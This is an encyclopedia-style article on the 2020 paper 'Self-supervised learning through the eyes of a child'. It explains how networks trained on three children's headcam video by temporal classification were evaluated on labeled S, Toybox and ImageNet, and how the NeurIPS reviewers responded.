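# "Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child" (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020)

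## What did the paper ask, and what did the children's cameras record?

*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) is a machine learning paper by Emin Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Brenden Lake of New York University. They posted a first version on 31 July 2020 and presented the paper as a poster that December at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. They took video from cameras that three young children had worn on their heads, trained a separate neural network on each child's video without human labels, and tested whether the networks could then tell apart the things a small child sees every day. The paper uses tools from computer vision to study a centuries-old question in developmental psychology.

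### Nature, nurture and inductive bias

Infants have expectations about the world within months of birth. Orhan and colleagues asked how much of this early knowledge "generic learning mechanisms applied to sensory data" can explain, and how much requires "more substantive innate inductive biases". They acknowledged that nobody can yet answer this in full, so they focused on the development of high-level visual categories such as "cat" or "chair", where they thought progress was possible.

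An inductive bias is an assumption that a learner has before it sees any data and that favours some conclusions over others. For example, a program that can only draw straight lines is biased towards them, and will fit one even to points that follow a curve. Every learner has some bias, because data alone never determine what comes next, so the dispute is about how specific the built-in assumptions have to be. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) name two biases in their own networks: large patterns consist of smaller ones, and a pattern stays the same pattern wherever it appears in the image. They consider these very generic, unlike assumptions about objects, agents, places or language. In this sense, a generic learner starts with no assumptions specific to objects, people or categories.

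Orhan, Gupta and Lake motivate their question with two findings about infants. At three to four months, infants can already tell some visual categories apart, and at six to nine months they know something about what common nouns refer to.

Since infants cannot report what they see, experimenters measure where they look. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* describes a typical test. The infant sees eight pictures of different cats, for ten seconds each, and then two new pictures side by side, one of a new cat and one of a dog. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, so a longer look at the dog suggests that the infant has formed a category that includes the new cat but not the dog. Infants seem to learn finer distinctions quickly. In work by Quinn and Johnson, reviewed in *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood*, two-month-olds distinguished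 mammals from furniture but not cats from other animals.

This result suggests that, to a three-month-old, one cat already looks more like another cat than like a dog. It does not show that infants arrived at the laboratory with the concept of a cat. *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* makes clear that the procedure measures how rapidly they form a category while they are there. The similarity they see between cats still needs explaining, and researchers can look for a similarity of this kind in a neural network.

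The evidence on nouns is weaker. According to *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?*, earlier studies found that infants understand words for body parts and food from about six months. The Norwegian infants showed word knowledge only when they had an extra cue, a difference in how often infants hear the two words being compared. In *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations*, Steil, Friedrich and Schild (2021) showed pairs of pictures to 42 infants aged 6 to 14 months who were learning German, while an unfamiliar man named one of the pictures. Overall, the infants did not look more at the named picture, and they too did better when the two words differed in frequency. The finding at three to four months matters more for a study of vision alone.

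### Two traditions

One answer is that children start with a good deal of knowledge. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has developed this view, called core knowledge, for decades. In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue that humans have a few separate systems for representing objects, actions, number and space, with perhaps a fifth for social partners, and that new skills and beliefs build on these. The system for objects rests on three principles: objects move as connected wholes (cohesion), they travel along unbroken paths (continuity), and they do not act on each other at a distance (contact). Part of the evidence is that newborn infants and newly hatched chicks show some of these abilities before they have any visual experience. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) now counts at least six systems, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry,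 and holds that children learn fast and flexibly because they have them.

The other tradition attributes children's understanding of the world to experience. Spelke and Kinzler, who reject this view, trace it to Locke and Hume and say it treats the mind as "a single learning system that copes with all the diversity of life". Neural network researchers revived the idea in the 1980s. Orhan and Lake describe it more sympathetically, as the view that a child's experience is rich enough for the child to build an internal model of the world without innate biases about objects or agents.

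A generic learner that succeeded in learning categories would settle less between them than one might expect. Spelke and Kinzler state that infants do not have special systems for narrower classes of things such as foods or artifacts, so a network that learns "chair" from video does not contradict their account of objects. It bears more directly on proposals, which Orhan and Lake list separately, that children have innate biases in how they sort objects into categories and attach names to them. If a learner without such biases learns the categories from a child's own visual input, the argument that children must have the biases is weaker, though they might still have them.

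A child's own visual input matters here because networks that recognise objects well usually learn from millions of internet photographs, which no infant has seen. Orhan (2021) explains in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* that this leaves the debate unresolved, because critics can always reply that the network needed far more data than a person does and would need less if engineers built in more human-like biases. Giving a generic learner the kind and amount of experience that a person gets would test this. If it reaches human competence, it uses data at least as efficiently as people do. If it falls far short, it needs further kinds of input, stronger biases, or both.

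### Learning and testing without labels

Infants don't get captions for what they see, so Orhan, Gupta and Lake needed a training method that works without them. They used self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data itself. For example, a network can be trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture, using the original picture as the correct answer. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) later trained networks this way on child headcam video in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, hiding 90% of each clip. In the 2020 paper's main task, temporal classification, the network instead learns to identify which stretch of the video a frame comes from.

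The researchers mainly want the representation that the network builds while learning to fill in the patches, called its embedding. This is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that the network computes for each image. Two views of the same mug, one from above and one from the side, differ in almost every pixel, but a good network gives them similar lists.

To find out whether embeddings separate cats from chairs, researchers use a linear readout. They freeze the network so that it can learn nothing more, and train one layer on top of it with labelled images. If z is the embedding of an image, the score for a category c is

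score(c) = w_c · z + b_c

where w_c is a list of weights, one for each number in z, and b_c is a constant. The readout multiplies, adds up, and picks the category with the highest score. Suppose that one number in the embedding happens to be high for furry things and another for things with legs and a flat seat. A readout can then tell cats from chairs with a few large weights. If the embedding mixes the two up, no choice of weights will help much, since a readout this simple can only draw flat boundaries between categories.

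Labels come in only at the test, after the network has finished learning from the video. The claim is that the network's embedding makes the category *cat* easy to pick out once someone supplies examples, which is weaker than claiming that the network learned the category by itself. The parallel with infants, who form a cat category from eight pictures, is loose because a readout may get thousands of labelled examples. Orhan doubts that a linear readout has any clear meaning for humans.

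### SAYCam

The video comes from SAYCam, a dataset that Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) collected from three children, S, A and Y, between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. S lived near Adelaide, Australia, and A and Y lived in the United States. All three families spoke only English, all three mothers were psychologists, and none of the children had a sibling during the recording period, so the households are not a random sample. S was diagnosed with autism at age three, after the recordings had ended.

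Each child wore a small camera near the middle of the forehead, with a fisheye lens that widened its view from 47 by 36 degrees to 109 by 70 degrees. It recorded low-resolution (480p) video at up to 30 frames a second. The plan was to record twice a week, once at a fixed time and once at a random time. Each session continued until the battery died or 90 minutes had passed, and usually lasted 60 to 80 minutes. Later users of the data report one to two hours of video a week. The children wore the cameras at home, in cars and around their neighbourhoods.

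The families did not follow the recording plan exactly. Most of Y's recordings were made between seven and ten in the morning, and they ended early because of the COVID-19 pandemic and the birth of a sibling. When a child kept refusing to wear the camera, the parents filmed with it set down nearby, so some of the footage shows the child instead of the child's view. Sullivan and colleagues list these videos.

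Orhan, Gupta and Lake report 221 hours of video for S, 141 for A and 137 for Y. Later papers by Orhan and Lake and by Orhan, Wang and colleagues give 194 hours for S, as does *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), and none explains the change. The lower figure does not look like a settled correction, since Vong and Lake (2026) return to 221 hours in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*.

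Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained a separate network on each child's recordings. Pooling the three records into one set of about 500 hours would probably have helped a network by giving it more data, but a real child learns only from their own experience. Orhan and Lake, who kept to the same practice, explain that they train on individual children to simulate the child's learning problem as closely as possible. Separate models also show whether a result depends on one particular household.

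Orhan, Gupta and Lake used the images and left out the sound because they had narrowed their question to what vision alone can supply. A parent who says "look at the cat" provides something close to a label. If the training data included speech, it would be hard to know whether the category was learned from how cats look or from the word.

### How much experience is this?

Two hundred hours of video is a fair amount for a machine learning dataset, but it is a tiny part of a childhood. It amounts to a little over 8 full days, or about 17 days of 12 waking hours each.

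| Child | Age in months | Hours of video | Days of 24 hours | Days of 12 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (2020 figure) | 6–30 | 221 | 9.2 | 18.4 |
| S (later figure) | 6–30 | 194 | 8.1 | 16.2 |
| A | 8–31 | 141 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| Y | 7–24 | 137 | 5.7 | 11.4 |

The 2020 paper reports about one week of experience per child and later work reports a couple of weeks because they define a day differently, though the amount of video barely changed. Orhan, Wang and colleagues, for instance, give both figures for S, roughly 8 days, or 16 days after allowing for sleep.

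Comparisons with a child's total visual experience also depend on whether sleep is counted. Sullivan and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with the observation that a child's visual experience up to age two and a half would be two orders of magnitude larger than the dataset. Two and a half years contain about 21,900 hours, roughly 100 times the 221 hours recorded from S. Counting only 12 waking hours a day lowers the ratio to about 50. The team behind BabyView, a newer headcam project, counts 4,000 hours as one year of a child's life, according to the project's *Dataset* page. By that measure, S's recordings cover about three weeks.

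Nobody has yet recorded many more hours from a single child. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) reports that BabyView's 2026 release holds 2,701 hours from 51 children. Among the 48 children recorded mostly in English, the longest record is 192 hours, slightly less than the lower figure for S.

The "one week of experience" is spread over as much as two years, so it contains more seasons, rooms and toys than a real week would. The recordings also begin at six to eight months, when infants can already tell cats from dogs. The networks therefore learn from the sort of thing a young child sees, but not from the particular experience that gave three-month-olds this ability.

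### Labeled S

To test the networks on things from a child's own world, Orhan, Gupta and Lake built a set of labelled frames from S's video, which later papers call labeled S. People who transcribed the recordings for SAYCam had already noted what was said and when, and which objects were relevant, visually salient or in use at that moment. These annotations covered about 25% of S's video, or some 55 hours. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, the class labels come mainly from a transcript field for the object being looked at.

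Orhan, Gupta and Lake took the 30 classes with the most frames and removed two, "mom" and "book". They then cleaned the remaining labels by hand, presumably because a note about what a child is looking at during an utterance will not match every frame around it. Finally, they dropped any class with fewer than 100 frames, which left 26 classes and about 58,000 frames.

Because of how its categories were selected, the test covers only things that appeared most often in one boy's surroundings and that an adult transcriber thought worth noting, so it leaves out rare objects. It includes both objects and places. Six years later, Vong and Lake still use 22 of the categories to test whether networks can match words to what S saw.

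## How does temporal classification learn without labels?

When a network trains on labelled photographs, every picture marked "cat" has the same right answer, so the network learns to ignore differences in pose and light. Temporal classification assigns right answers by time alone. Frames from the same few minutes of video share one, so the network learns to ignore whatever varies between them.

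### The slowness principle

As a child looks around a kitchen, nearly every pixel changes from one second to the next, while the room, the table and the people stay the same for minutes. A network that ignores the fast changes and tracks the slow ones might therefore learn to represent objects and places. Orhan, Gupta and Lake took this idea from two older works. In *Learning invariance from transformation sequences* (1991), Peter Földiák simulated neurons that learned from moving lines. Each neuron's learning depended partly on its recent activity, so a neuron that had just responded to a line in one position learned to respond to the same line in the next position. Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski turned the idea into an optimisation problem in *Slow feature analysis* (2002). They looked for functions of the input whose output y(t) changes as slowly as possible, which means minimising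 the average of (dy/dt)² while keeping the variance of y at 1. Without the variance condition, the best solution would be a constant output, which carries no information.

Later work with infants' headcam video gives the principle some support. In *baby-vision-curriculum*, Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues grouped the video by the infants' age and got the best results when training began with video from the youngest. They traced the benefit to the slowness and simplicity of what the youngest infants see.

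### The algorithm

The researchers join one child's recordings end to end, cut the result into segments of equal length, and use the number of the segment as the label of every frame in it. For a frame t seconds into the joined video and a segment length of L seconds,

label(t) = ⌊t / L⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the best model L was 288 seconds, just under five minutes, with five frames sampled per second. Two hundred hours of video is 720,000 seconds, which makes 2,500 segments of 1,440 frames each. For a frame exactly one hour in, 3,600 / 288 = 12.5, so the frame belongs to the thirteenth segment and sits right in the middle of it.

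A MobileNetV2, a fairly small image-recognition network, turns each frame x into an embedding f(x) of 1,280 numbers. An output layer computes a score for every segment from the embedding and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(w_k · f(x) + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · f(x) + b_j)

Here w_k and b_k are the weights and the constant for segment k, and the sum runs over all the segments. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for N frames x_i with labels y_i is

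loss = −(1/N) Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i)

A frame adds about 0.7 to the sum if the network gives its segment a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability is one in a hundred. A network that computed the same embedding for every frame could do no better than give each segment a probability of one in 2,500, for a loss of 7.8 per frame. The loss therefore rules out constant output, which Wiskott and Sejnowski needed a special condition to exclude.

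The segment numbers are only names. Mistaking segment 13 for segment 14 doesn't give a smaller loss than mistaking it for segment 2,000, so training doesn't depend on the order of events. The video is also cut into segments without regard to where one recording ends and the next begins. With recordings of 60 to 80 minutes, roughly one segment in fifteen will contain frames from two different days.

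Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained their best models for six passes through the video. By the end, the models assigned 80–85% of the training frames to the right segment, compared with about 1 in 2,500 for random guessing. The researchers then discarded the output layer, because predicting segments was useful only for training, and kept the embedding.

### An earlier version of the algorithm

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) had already described nearly the same algorithm in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. They cut a time series into segments, trained a network to predict which segment each data point came from, and kept the last hidden layer. The first version of *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* calls its objective "novel" in one place and "adapted" in another. The revised version adds a credit to Hyvärinen and Morioka.

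The older work also has a theory of why the method should find anything useful. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that, with unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and segments of equal length, the score for a segment k tends towards

w_k · f(x) + b_k = log p_k(x) − log p_1(x)

where p_k(x) is the probability density of x in segment k. In other words, the network learns how much likelier an image is in one segment than in another. They then suppose that the data are a smooth, invertible mixture of independent hidden sources whose statistics change from segment to segment. In that case, given some further technical conditions, the learned features match a fixed function of each source, up to a linear transformation. A linear readout can undo a linear transformation, so this would be a very good embedding to have. They tested the theory on artificial data with 20 sources.

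Headcam video does not meet these conditions. For example, cats and sofas do not appear independently of each other, and 200 hours is far from unlimited data. The theorem helps explain how predicting which segment a frame came from can uncover hidden causes, but it does not guarantee that the causes found in a child's video will be cats and chairs.

### Why categories might emerge, and what else might

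Suppose a cat spends about five minutes on the living-room floor. It walks, turns and curls up, and the child's head moves the whole time. All 1,440 frames have the same label, so detecting something they share, such as the cat, helps the network predict that label.

The training also works against learning categories. Images of the same cat on Monday and on Thursday belong to different segments, and the network has to tell them apart. It can still learn about cats because it has to distinguish thousands of segments with only 1,280 numbers, so it benefits from features that help with many segments at once. A number that is high whenever a cat is in view separates every segment with a cat from every segment without one, and other numbers can separate Monday from Thursday. A linear readout can then detect cats by giving most of its weight to the first number and little to the others.

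Those 1,440 frames share more than the cat. If only one segment comes from a room with yellow walls, the colour yellow is enough to identify it. A patterned rug, the evening light or a smear on the lens would also do. This is an inference from the loss function, not a result from the paper, but some of the paper's methods make such shortcuts harder. Part of the footage had a time stamp along the bottom edge, and Orhan, Gupta and Lake cropped it out. The time stamp could have identified the segment. They also changed the colours of most training frames at random and turned about a fifth of them grey, so the exact shade of a wall became a poor clue.

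The model can still use background objects as clues. When Orhan, Gupta and Lake mapped which parts of an image led their model to answer "cat", the area was usually larger than the cat, and they suggest that the model may also rely on context. But models trained on video from A and Y did well on frames from S's home, which they could not have done by memorising the backgrounds in their own children's homes.

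### The contrastive rivals

In 2020 the most successful self-supervised methods used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related images similar embeddings and unrelated images different ones. Orhan, Gupta and Lake compared temporal classification with two versions of a leading contrastive method, momentum contrast (MoCo). Static MoCo treats the video's frames as unrelated images. It makes two randomly altered copies of a frame and trains the network to make their embeddings similar to each other and different from those of other frames. Temporal MoCo also makes each frame's embedding similar to those of its two immediate neighbours.

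| Objective | Which images should be alike | Time they span at 5 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| Static MoCo | Altered copies of one frame | None |
| Temporal MoCo | A frame and its two neighbours | 0.4 seconds |
| Temporal classification | All frames in a segment | 288 seconds |

Temporal classification beat both static and temporal MoCo in every test, by about 11 points or more on labeled S. Temporal MoCo did only slightly better than static MoCo, so adding information about time was not enough alone. The span of time probably matters, because a child's view hardly changes in a fifth of a second, and a network that treats neighbouring frames as alike learns to ignore little more than a slight shake of the head. Temporal MoCo even learns to separate frames recorded half a second apart, although they almost certainly show the same thing.

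Yang and Ren (2025), in *Memory Storyboard*, offer a similar explanation for the weakness of SimCLR, another contrastive method, which they trained on S's video in its original order. Frames from the same moment are often in the same training batch, and SimCLR treats them as unrelated even when they are nearly identical. Shuffled training, as in the 2020 paper, makes such pairs rarer, so this can explain only part of the contrastive method's weakness in that paper.

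The comparison also somewhat favoured temporal classification. Orhan, Gupta and Lake ran MoCo with its published settings, which its developers had chosen for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled internet photographs. For temporal classification, they tried several settings on the headcam video and kept the model that did best on the labelled tests. Still, tuning alone seems unlikely to account for the 11-point difference.

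### Frame rate, segment length and augmentation

Accuracy on labeled S rose when Orhan, Gupta and Lake sampled more frames per second, when they used longer segments, and when they altered the colours of the training frames. They see the extra frames as another kind of data augmentation, since these add variation just as the colour changes do. The need for colour changes is a problem for a model of how children learn, because children don't see their surroundings change colour at random, and the authors list it as a limitation.

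Orhan, Gupta and Lake found it interesting that the best segment length was so long, about five minutes (288 seconds), and they relate it to how quickly meaningful changes happen in the video. But this was also the longest setting in the results they submitted, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked what would happen with longer segments. They had tried 576 seconds, and accuracy barely changed, from 58.4% to 58.6%. They expected accuracy to fall at some point as segments got longer.

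Yang and Ren did find that accuracy fell when they tried average segment lengths from one to ten minutes in their own method, with ten minutes giving worse results than five. Their results are fairly close to those from 2020, although they present them as different. In both, accuracy improves or holds steady up to about five minutes. Doubling the length again does slight harm in Yang and Ren's results and none in the 2020 results. Yang and Ren's method also places its cuts differently and trains on a second objective at the same time, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

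No one numbers the segments of a child's experience, but Orhan, Gupta and Lake wanted to measure what is learnable in principle and did not require the algorithm to be psychologically plausible. If the brain does something similar, it probably does not start a new segment every 288 seconds. Yang and Ren cite evidence that people, including infants, divide experience at the boundaries between events.

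### How the objective has fared since

In 2021, Orhan compared temporal classification with a stronger competitor, DINO, which does not use time. DINO trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives a differently altered copy of the same image. The teacher is a running average of past versions of the student. Orhan trained networks with each method on 1,301 hours of video, about half of it films and the rest mostly headcam recordings, and on smaller samples. He then fine-tuned the networks on 13,000 labelled ImageNet photographs and measured top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right category was among a network's top five predictions. The table gives averages over three runs.

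| Hours of video | Segments of 288 seconds | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | about 16 | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| 13 | about 160 | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| 130 | about 1,600 | 34.9% | 39.0% |
| 1,301 | 16,279 | 42.6% | 43.7% |

Small samples may hurt temporal classification so much because they contain few segments. With 1.3 hours of video, the network has to tell only about 16 segments apart, and the colour of the rooms might well be enough for that. DINO's task does not get easier in this way. A single child's record in SAYCam is closest in size to the 130-hour sample, where temporal classification was four points behind DINO despite having a much larger network (about 88 million parameters against 25 million). Orhan used a smaller network for DINO because it needed more memory. After training on all 1,301 hours, temporal classification did better than DINO on distorted and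 stylised images (29.2% against 25.9%), but it again had the larger network.

Other groups have used the objective mainly as a baseline. In *Online Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations and Categories*, Ren, Scott and colleagues (2021) reproduced the model for child S. It did better than their own system, which learned from the video as a continuous stream. They attribute this to the model's training on randomly ordered frames from the whole video, which a child cannot do.

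Temporal classification lost most of its advantage over contrastive learning when Yang and Ren trained networks on S's video in a single pass, in order, with a memory of at most 50,000 past frames. It reached 22.7% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, similar to SimCLR's 23.8%. Yang and Ren's own method also uses temporal classes, but it looks for the boundaries between scenes by choosing segments whose frames have similar embeddings. It also trains on a contrastive objective, and the better of its two versions reached 28.9% in their main comparison.

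Two of their experiments test design choices in the 2020 paper. In the first, they gave a new segment the label of an old one if the two looked very similar, so that a second visit to the dining table no longer counted as a new class. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by about two points in the SimCLR version of their method and left accuracy on labeled S unchanged. Training the network to distinguish the same cat on different days therefore seems to do little harm to what it learns about the child's own world. In the second, they replaced their contrastive loss for segments with the 2020 paper's cross-entropy loss, and the older loss did better in nearly every comparison. They kept the contrastive loss because a classifier needs a new output for every new segment and a child's video stream has no fixed end.

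Orhan and Lake switched to other algorithms, including DINO, for their 2024 study. Orhan, Wang and colleagues used time again by training a network to fill in gaps in video clips. It learned more accurate and more robust representations of objects than image-based networks trained on the same data, so the order of frames seems to hold useful information that single images lack. More recent work on SAYCam does not always use this information. *BabyVLM V2* (2026), for example, trains its vision network on individual frames with DINOv2, the successor to DINO.

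## What did the models learn to recognise, and how strong is the evidence?

After training, Orhan, Gupta and Lake froze each network and fitted linear readouts to its embedding, using labelled frames from S's video, then videos of toys, then internet photographs. They concluded that high-level visual representations emerge from a child's video. How strongly each test supports this conclusion depends largely on the data the network and the readout were trained on.

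### Frames from S's home

In the first test, Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained the readout on a random half of the frames in labeled S and tested it on the other half. TC-S, the model trained on S's video, reached 60.4% accuracy, according to their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers. Random guessing among the 26 categories would give about 4%. The paper's main text states only how the models ranked, and the values are shown in a bar chart.

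Orhan, Gupta and Lake compared the models with three baselines. The first was the same MobileNetV2 network with random weights, which shows how well the architecture performs without training. The second was HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), an older hand-designed method that divides an image into small squares and counts the edge directions in each. The third was a MobileNetV2 trained on over a million labelled photographs from ImageNet. TC-S did better than all three, so on these frames a child's unlabelled video was more useful for training than ImageNet's labelled photographs.

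The random split makes the test easier than it looks. The labelled frames are one second apart, so if a cat sleeps on the sofa for a minute, about 30 nearly identical pictures of it go into each half. The readout can then do well by recognising the scene. Orhan, Gupta and Lake therefore repeated the test on a tenth of the frames in labeled S, about 5,800 of them, spaced at least ten seconds apart.

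Later work suggests that near-duplicates affect accuracy. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* describes a video version of labeled S, made of short clips from the same recordings. When clips had to be at least four seconds apart, the accuracy of one of the paper's networks fell by about nine points. Part of the fall may have occurred because the rule also cut the number of clips from 24,421 to 7,285, leaving the readout with fewer examples.

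Temporal classification has a further problem that thinning does not solve. TC-S had already trained on the video that the labelled frames come from, learning which five-minute segment each frame belonged to, though without category labels. After thinning, a segment can still contain up to 29 labelled frames, some in the training half and some in the test half. A readout could therefore label a test frame "cat" because training frames from the same segment were labelled "cat", without recognising a cat. The readout could easily use segment information, because the discarded output layer was also a linear layer on the same embedding, and it picked the right segment for most of the frames it was trained on. It is unclear how much this helped TC-S.

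TC-A and TC-Y, the models trained on video from the other two children, also did well on labeled S without this advantage, so their results are stronger evidence than those of TC-S. Near-duplicate frames could still help their readouts, but could also help the readouts for HOG and the untrained network, so the lead of TC-A and TC-Y over those two baselines must come from something they learned from that video.

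Some of the networks' errors on labeled S may be due to the labels. Transcribers often listed several objects for the same moment, and Orhan, Gupta and Lake kept only the first. If a frame shows a cat on a couch and the cat was listed first, "couch" is counted as an error. They warn that some noise and ambiguity may remain in the labels.

The paper also includes four two-way tests, such as car against road. Cars and roads tend to appear together, so their surroundings are a poor clue for telling them apart. Many frames will also show both, which makes the labelling problem worse.

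### Toys

Labeled S can't show whether a network recognises a cat it has never seen, since most of its cat frames presumably show the same one or two animals. Toybox is better suited to this because it has 30 different objects in each of its 12 categories. It contains videos of toys and household objects being turned and moved by hand. The categories are airplane, ball, car, cat, cup, duck, giraffe, helicopter, horse, mug, spoon and truck. Orhan, Gupta and Lake took one frame per second, which gave about 7,000 per category, and split the frames in two ways.

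| Split | Frames for training the readout | Frames for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Frames of all 30 objects in a category | Other frames of the same 30 objects |
| Unseen objects | Frames of 27 objects | Frames of the other 3 objects |

The random split tests whether the readout can recognise a familiar toy airplane in a new position. The other split tests whether it can recognise a new toy airplane, which comes closer to what people mean by knowing a category. Orhan, Gupta and Lake called this "few-shot generalization" because the readout learns each category from only 27 objects, though these supply about 6,300 labelled frames per category. The test set has only three objects per category, so a single odd-looking toy accounts for about a third of that category's score.

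TC-S again did better than the MoCo models, HOG and the untrained network, but this time the network trained on ImageNet did better than TC-S. Orhan, Gupta and Lake pointed out that Toybox resembles ImageNet because in both a person deliberately filmed or photographed an object and put it in the centre, which is rarely the case in headcam frames.

The two datasets can also rank networks very differently. In *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, linear readouts on three networks trained on S's video gave these top-1 accuracies:

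| Network | Labeled S | Toybox |
|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNeXt-50 | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| DINO, vision transformer | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 58.8% | 33.4% |

VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of video clips, came within two points of TC-S's 60.4% on labeled S but got only a third of the toys right. A score of around 60% on frames from S's home is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how well a network recognises objects elsewhere.

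### Internet photographs

ImageNet was the hardest test, with 1,000 categories, many of which a small child would never see. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The readouts were trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, while the networks kept the weights they had learned from the children's video.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Temporal classification, all three children | about 25% |
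| TC-S | 20.9% |
| TC-A | 18.1% |
| TC-Y | 17.6% |
| MoCo, child S | 16.4% |
| Untrained network | 1.2% |

Among the three models trained on one child's video each, those with more video performed better, and pooling the video improved performance further, so the amount of data probably matters. But with only three children, differences between the households could explain the ranking just as well.

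All of the trained networks did far better than the untrained one, but each still misclassified at least three quarters of the photographs. Limited variety in the training video may be one reason. Orhan, Gupta and Lake took equally large samples from ImageNet and from S's video, passed both through a large existing network, and measured how many dimensions it took to describe each set of embeddings. The video's embeddings took fewer, as they had expected, because successive frames resemble each other.

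### Attention maps and single features

Accuracy doesn't show what a readout relies on, so Orhan, Gupta and Lake also mapped which parts of an image contributed to its answer. The last spatial layer of MobileNetV2 divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid and computes 1,280 features at each position. The embedding is the average of each feature over the 49 positions. If A_k(i, j) is the value of feature k at position (i, j) and w_ck is the readout's weight on that feature for category c, then

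M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_ck · A_k(i, j)

is the contribution of that position to category c. Averaging M_c over the grid and adding the constant b_c gives exactly the readout's score for the category. The authors enlarged the map to the size of the image and used it as a mask, so that only the influential areas stayed visible.

Some of the highlighting that the authors saw beyond the cat comes from the method itself, because each grid position covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-by-224 image and its features also depend on pixels further away. The authors judged that the highlighted places usually made sense for computers. These are impressions from example images, so they can't show how much the model relies on the object and how much on its surroundings.

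The other analysis looked for single features that act as category detectors. For each feature, Orhan, Gupta and Lake computed a class selectivity index,

CSI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the feature's mean response to the category that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean response to all the others. A feature with a mean response of 3 to cats and 1 to everything else has an index of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A feature that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

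The paper's examples include a feature with an index of 0.60 for couches, which means that it responds four times as strongly to couches as to other things, and features for puzzles, sand and greenery with indices just under 0.6. But overall, Orhan, Gupta and Lake found that the network spreads information about categories over many features. They considered this a good sign because Leavitt and Morcos had reported in 2020 that networks with distributed representations recognise objects better.

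### In what sense did categories emerge?

The networks trained without category labels, yet their embeddings separate categories much better than those of the same network with random weights. If "emergence" means this, the evidence is good, especially the results of TC-A and TC-Y on frames from S's home and the results on unseen toys. The tests don't show that the networks sort images into categories without a readout, and the selectivity analysis suggests that few single features could do so alone.

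The claim would be weaker if the readout needed thousands of labels to find the categories. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested this with another self-supervised network trained on S's video. The task was to pick the right image out of four, so random guessing would give 25%. A linear readout trained on all the available labels from labeled S reached 81.6%. It reached 77.2% with a tenth of the labels and 65.9% with a hundredth, which is at most about 580 frames. The categories were therefore fairly easy to find in that network's embedding. TC-S learned by a different method, so the result may not carry over to it exactly.

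### The NeurIPS reviews

All four NeurIPS reviewers of *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* liked its research question, but Reviewers 3 and 4 had doubts about the results.

Reviewer 3 called the ImageNet accuracy poor and said it seriously limited the paper's impact. The reviewer argued that a network that works only on easy datasets close to SAYCam is of little use when so many larger datasets exist. Orhan, Gupta and Lake replied that standard data augmentation raised TC-S's accuracy from 20.9% to 22.3%. They also corrected a typo in the submission that had listed the untrained network's accuracy as 10.2% instead of 1.2%, which made the benefit of training look much smaller than it was. Their main answer was that they wanted to know what a network can learn from a child's experience, not to set records, so switching to another dataset, as the reviewer had proposed, would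 have defeated the purpose. This is a fair answer to the objection about usefulness, but the low accuracy still limits how general the learned representation can be.

Reviewer 4 objected that TC-S succeeded mainly because it was tested on the dataset it had trained on, since it beat the ImageNet-trained network on labeled S but did much worse on Toybox. The authors did not answer this directly. They explained the Toybox result by saying that Toybox looks like ImageNet, which supports the objection because it implies that each network does best on images like those it trained on. The comparison on labeled S is therefore no evidence that headcam video is better training material in general. The objection is weaker against TC-A and TC-Y, which trained on video shot with the same type of camera as the test frames, also from a child's viewpoint, but in different homes.

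Reviewer 3 also found the attention maps unsurprising, since contrastive methods trained on still images produce similar ones, and noted that the paper did not cite the 2016 work that introduced class activation mapping, the technique behind the maps. The authors said they had noticed the overlap after submitting and had added the citation. They agreed that object grouping and motion would be worth studying later. The reviewer raised the score but still suspected the findings would hold for ordinary video too, and so might come more from the algorithm than from the child's data. Reviewer 4 had also asked for results on internet video. The authors replied that temporal classification suits long recordings of one person's life, while most video datasets consist of clips lasting tens of seconds. The claim about development is only that a child's video is enough, so it matters little here whether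 other video would have worked as well.

Reviewer 1, who favoured acceptance from the start, listed nine earlier papers on learning from video and on other self-supervised tasks that would have given readers more context. The authors promised to improve the discussion of related work. The same reviewer wanted an analysis of the model's mistakes. If it misclassified every cat seen from the front, for instance, that might point to something that has to be innate because learning does not supply it. The authors' reply did not address this request.

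Reviewer 2 asked for clearer explanations and a contrastive baseline that used time, which became temporal MoCo. The same reviewer considered the infant video the most valuable part of the submission, although Sullivan and colleagues had collected it. Reviewers 2, 3 and 4 all said they were raising their scores. According to the meta-review, the concerns about performance and other datasets ran counter to the study's main motivation, and agreement to accept the paper was unanimous.

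### Labeled S since 2020

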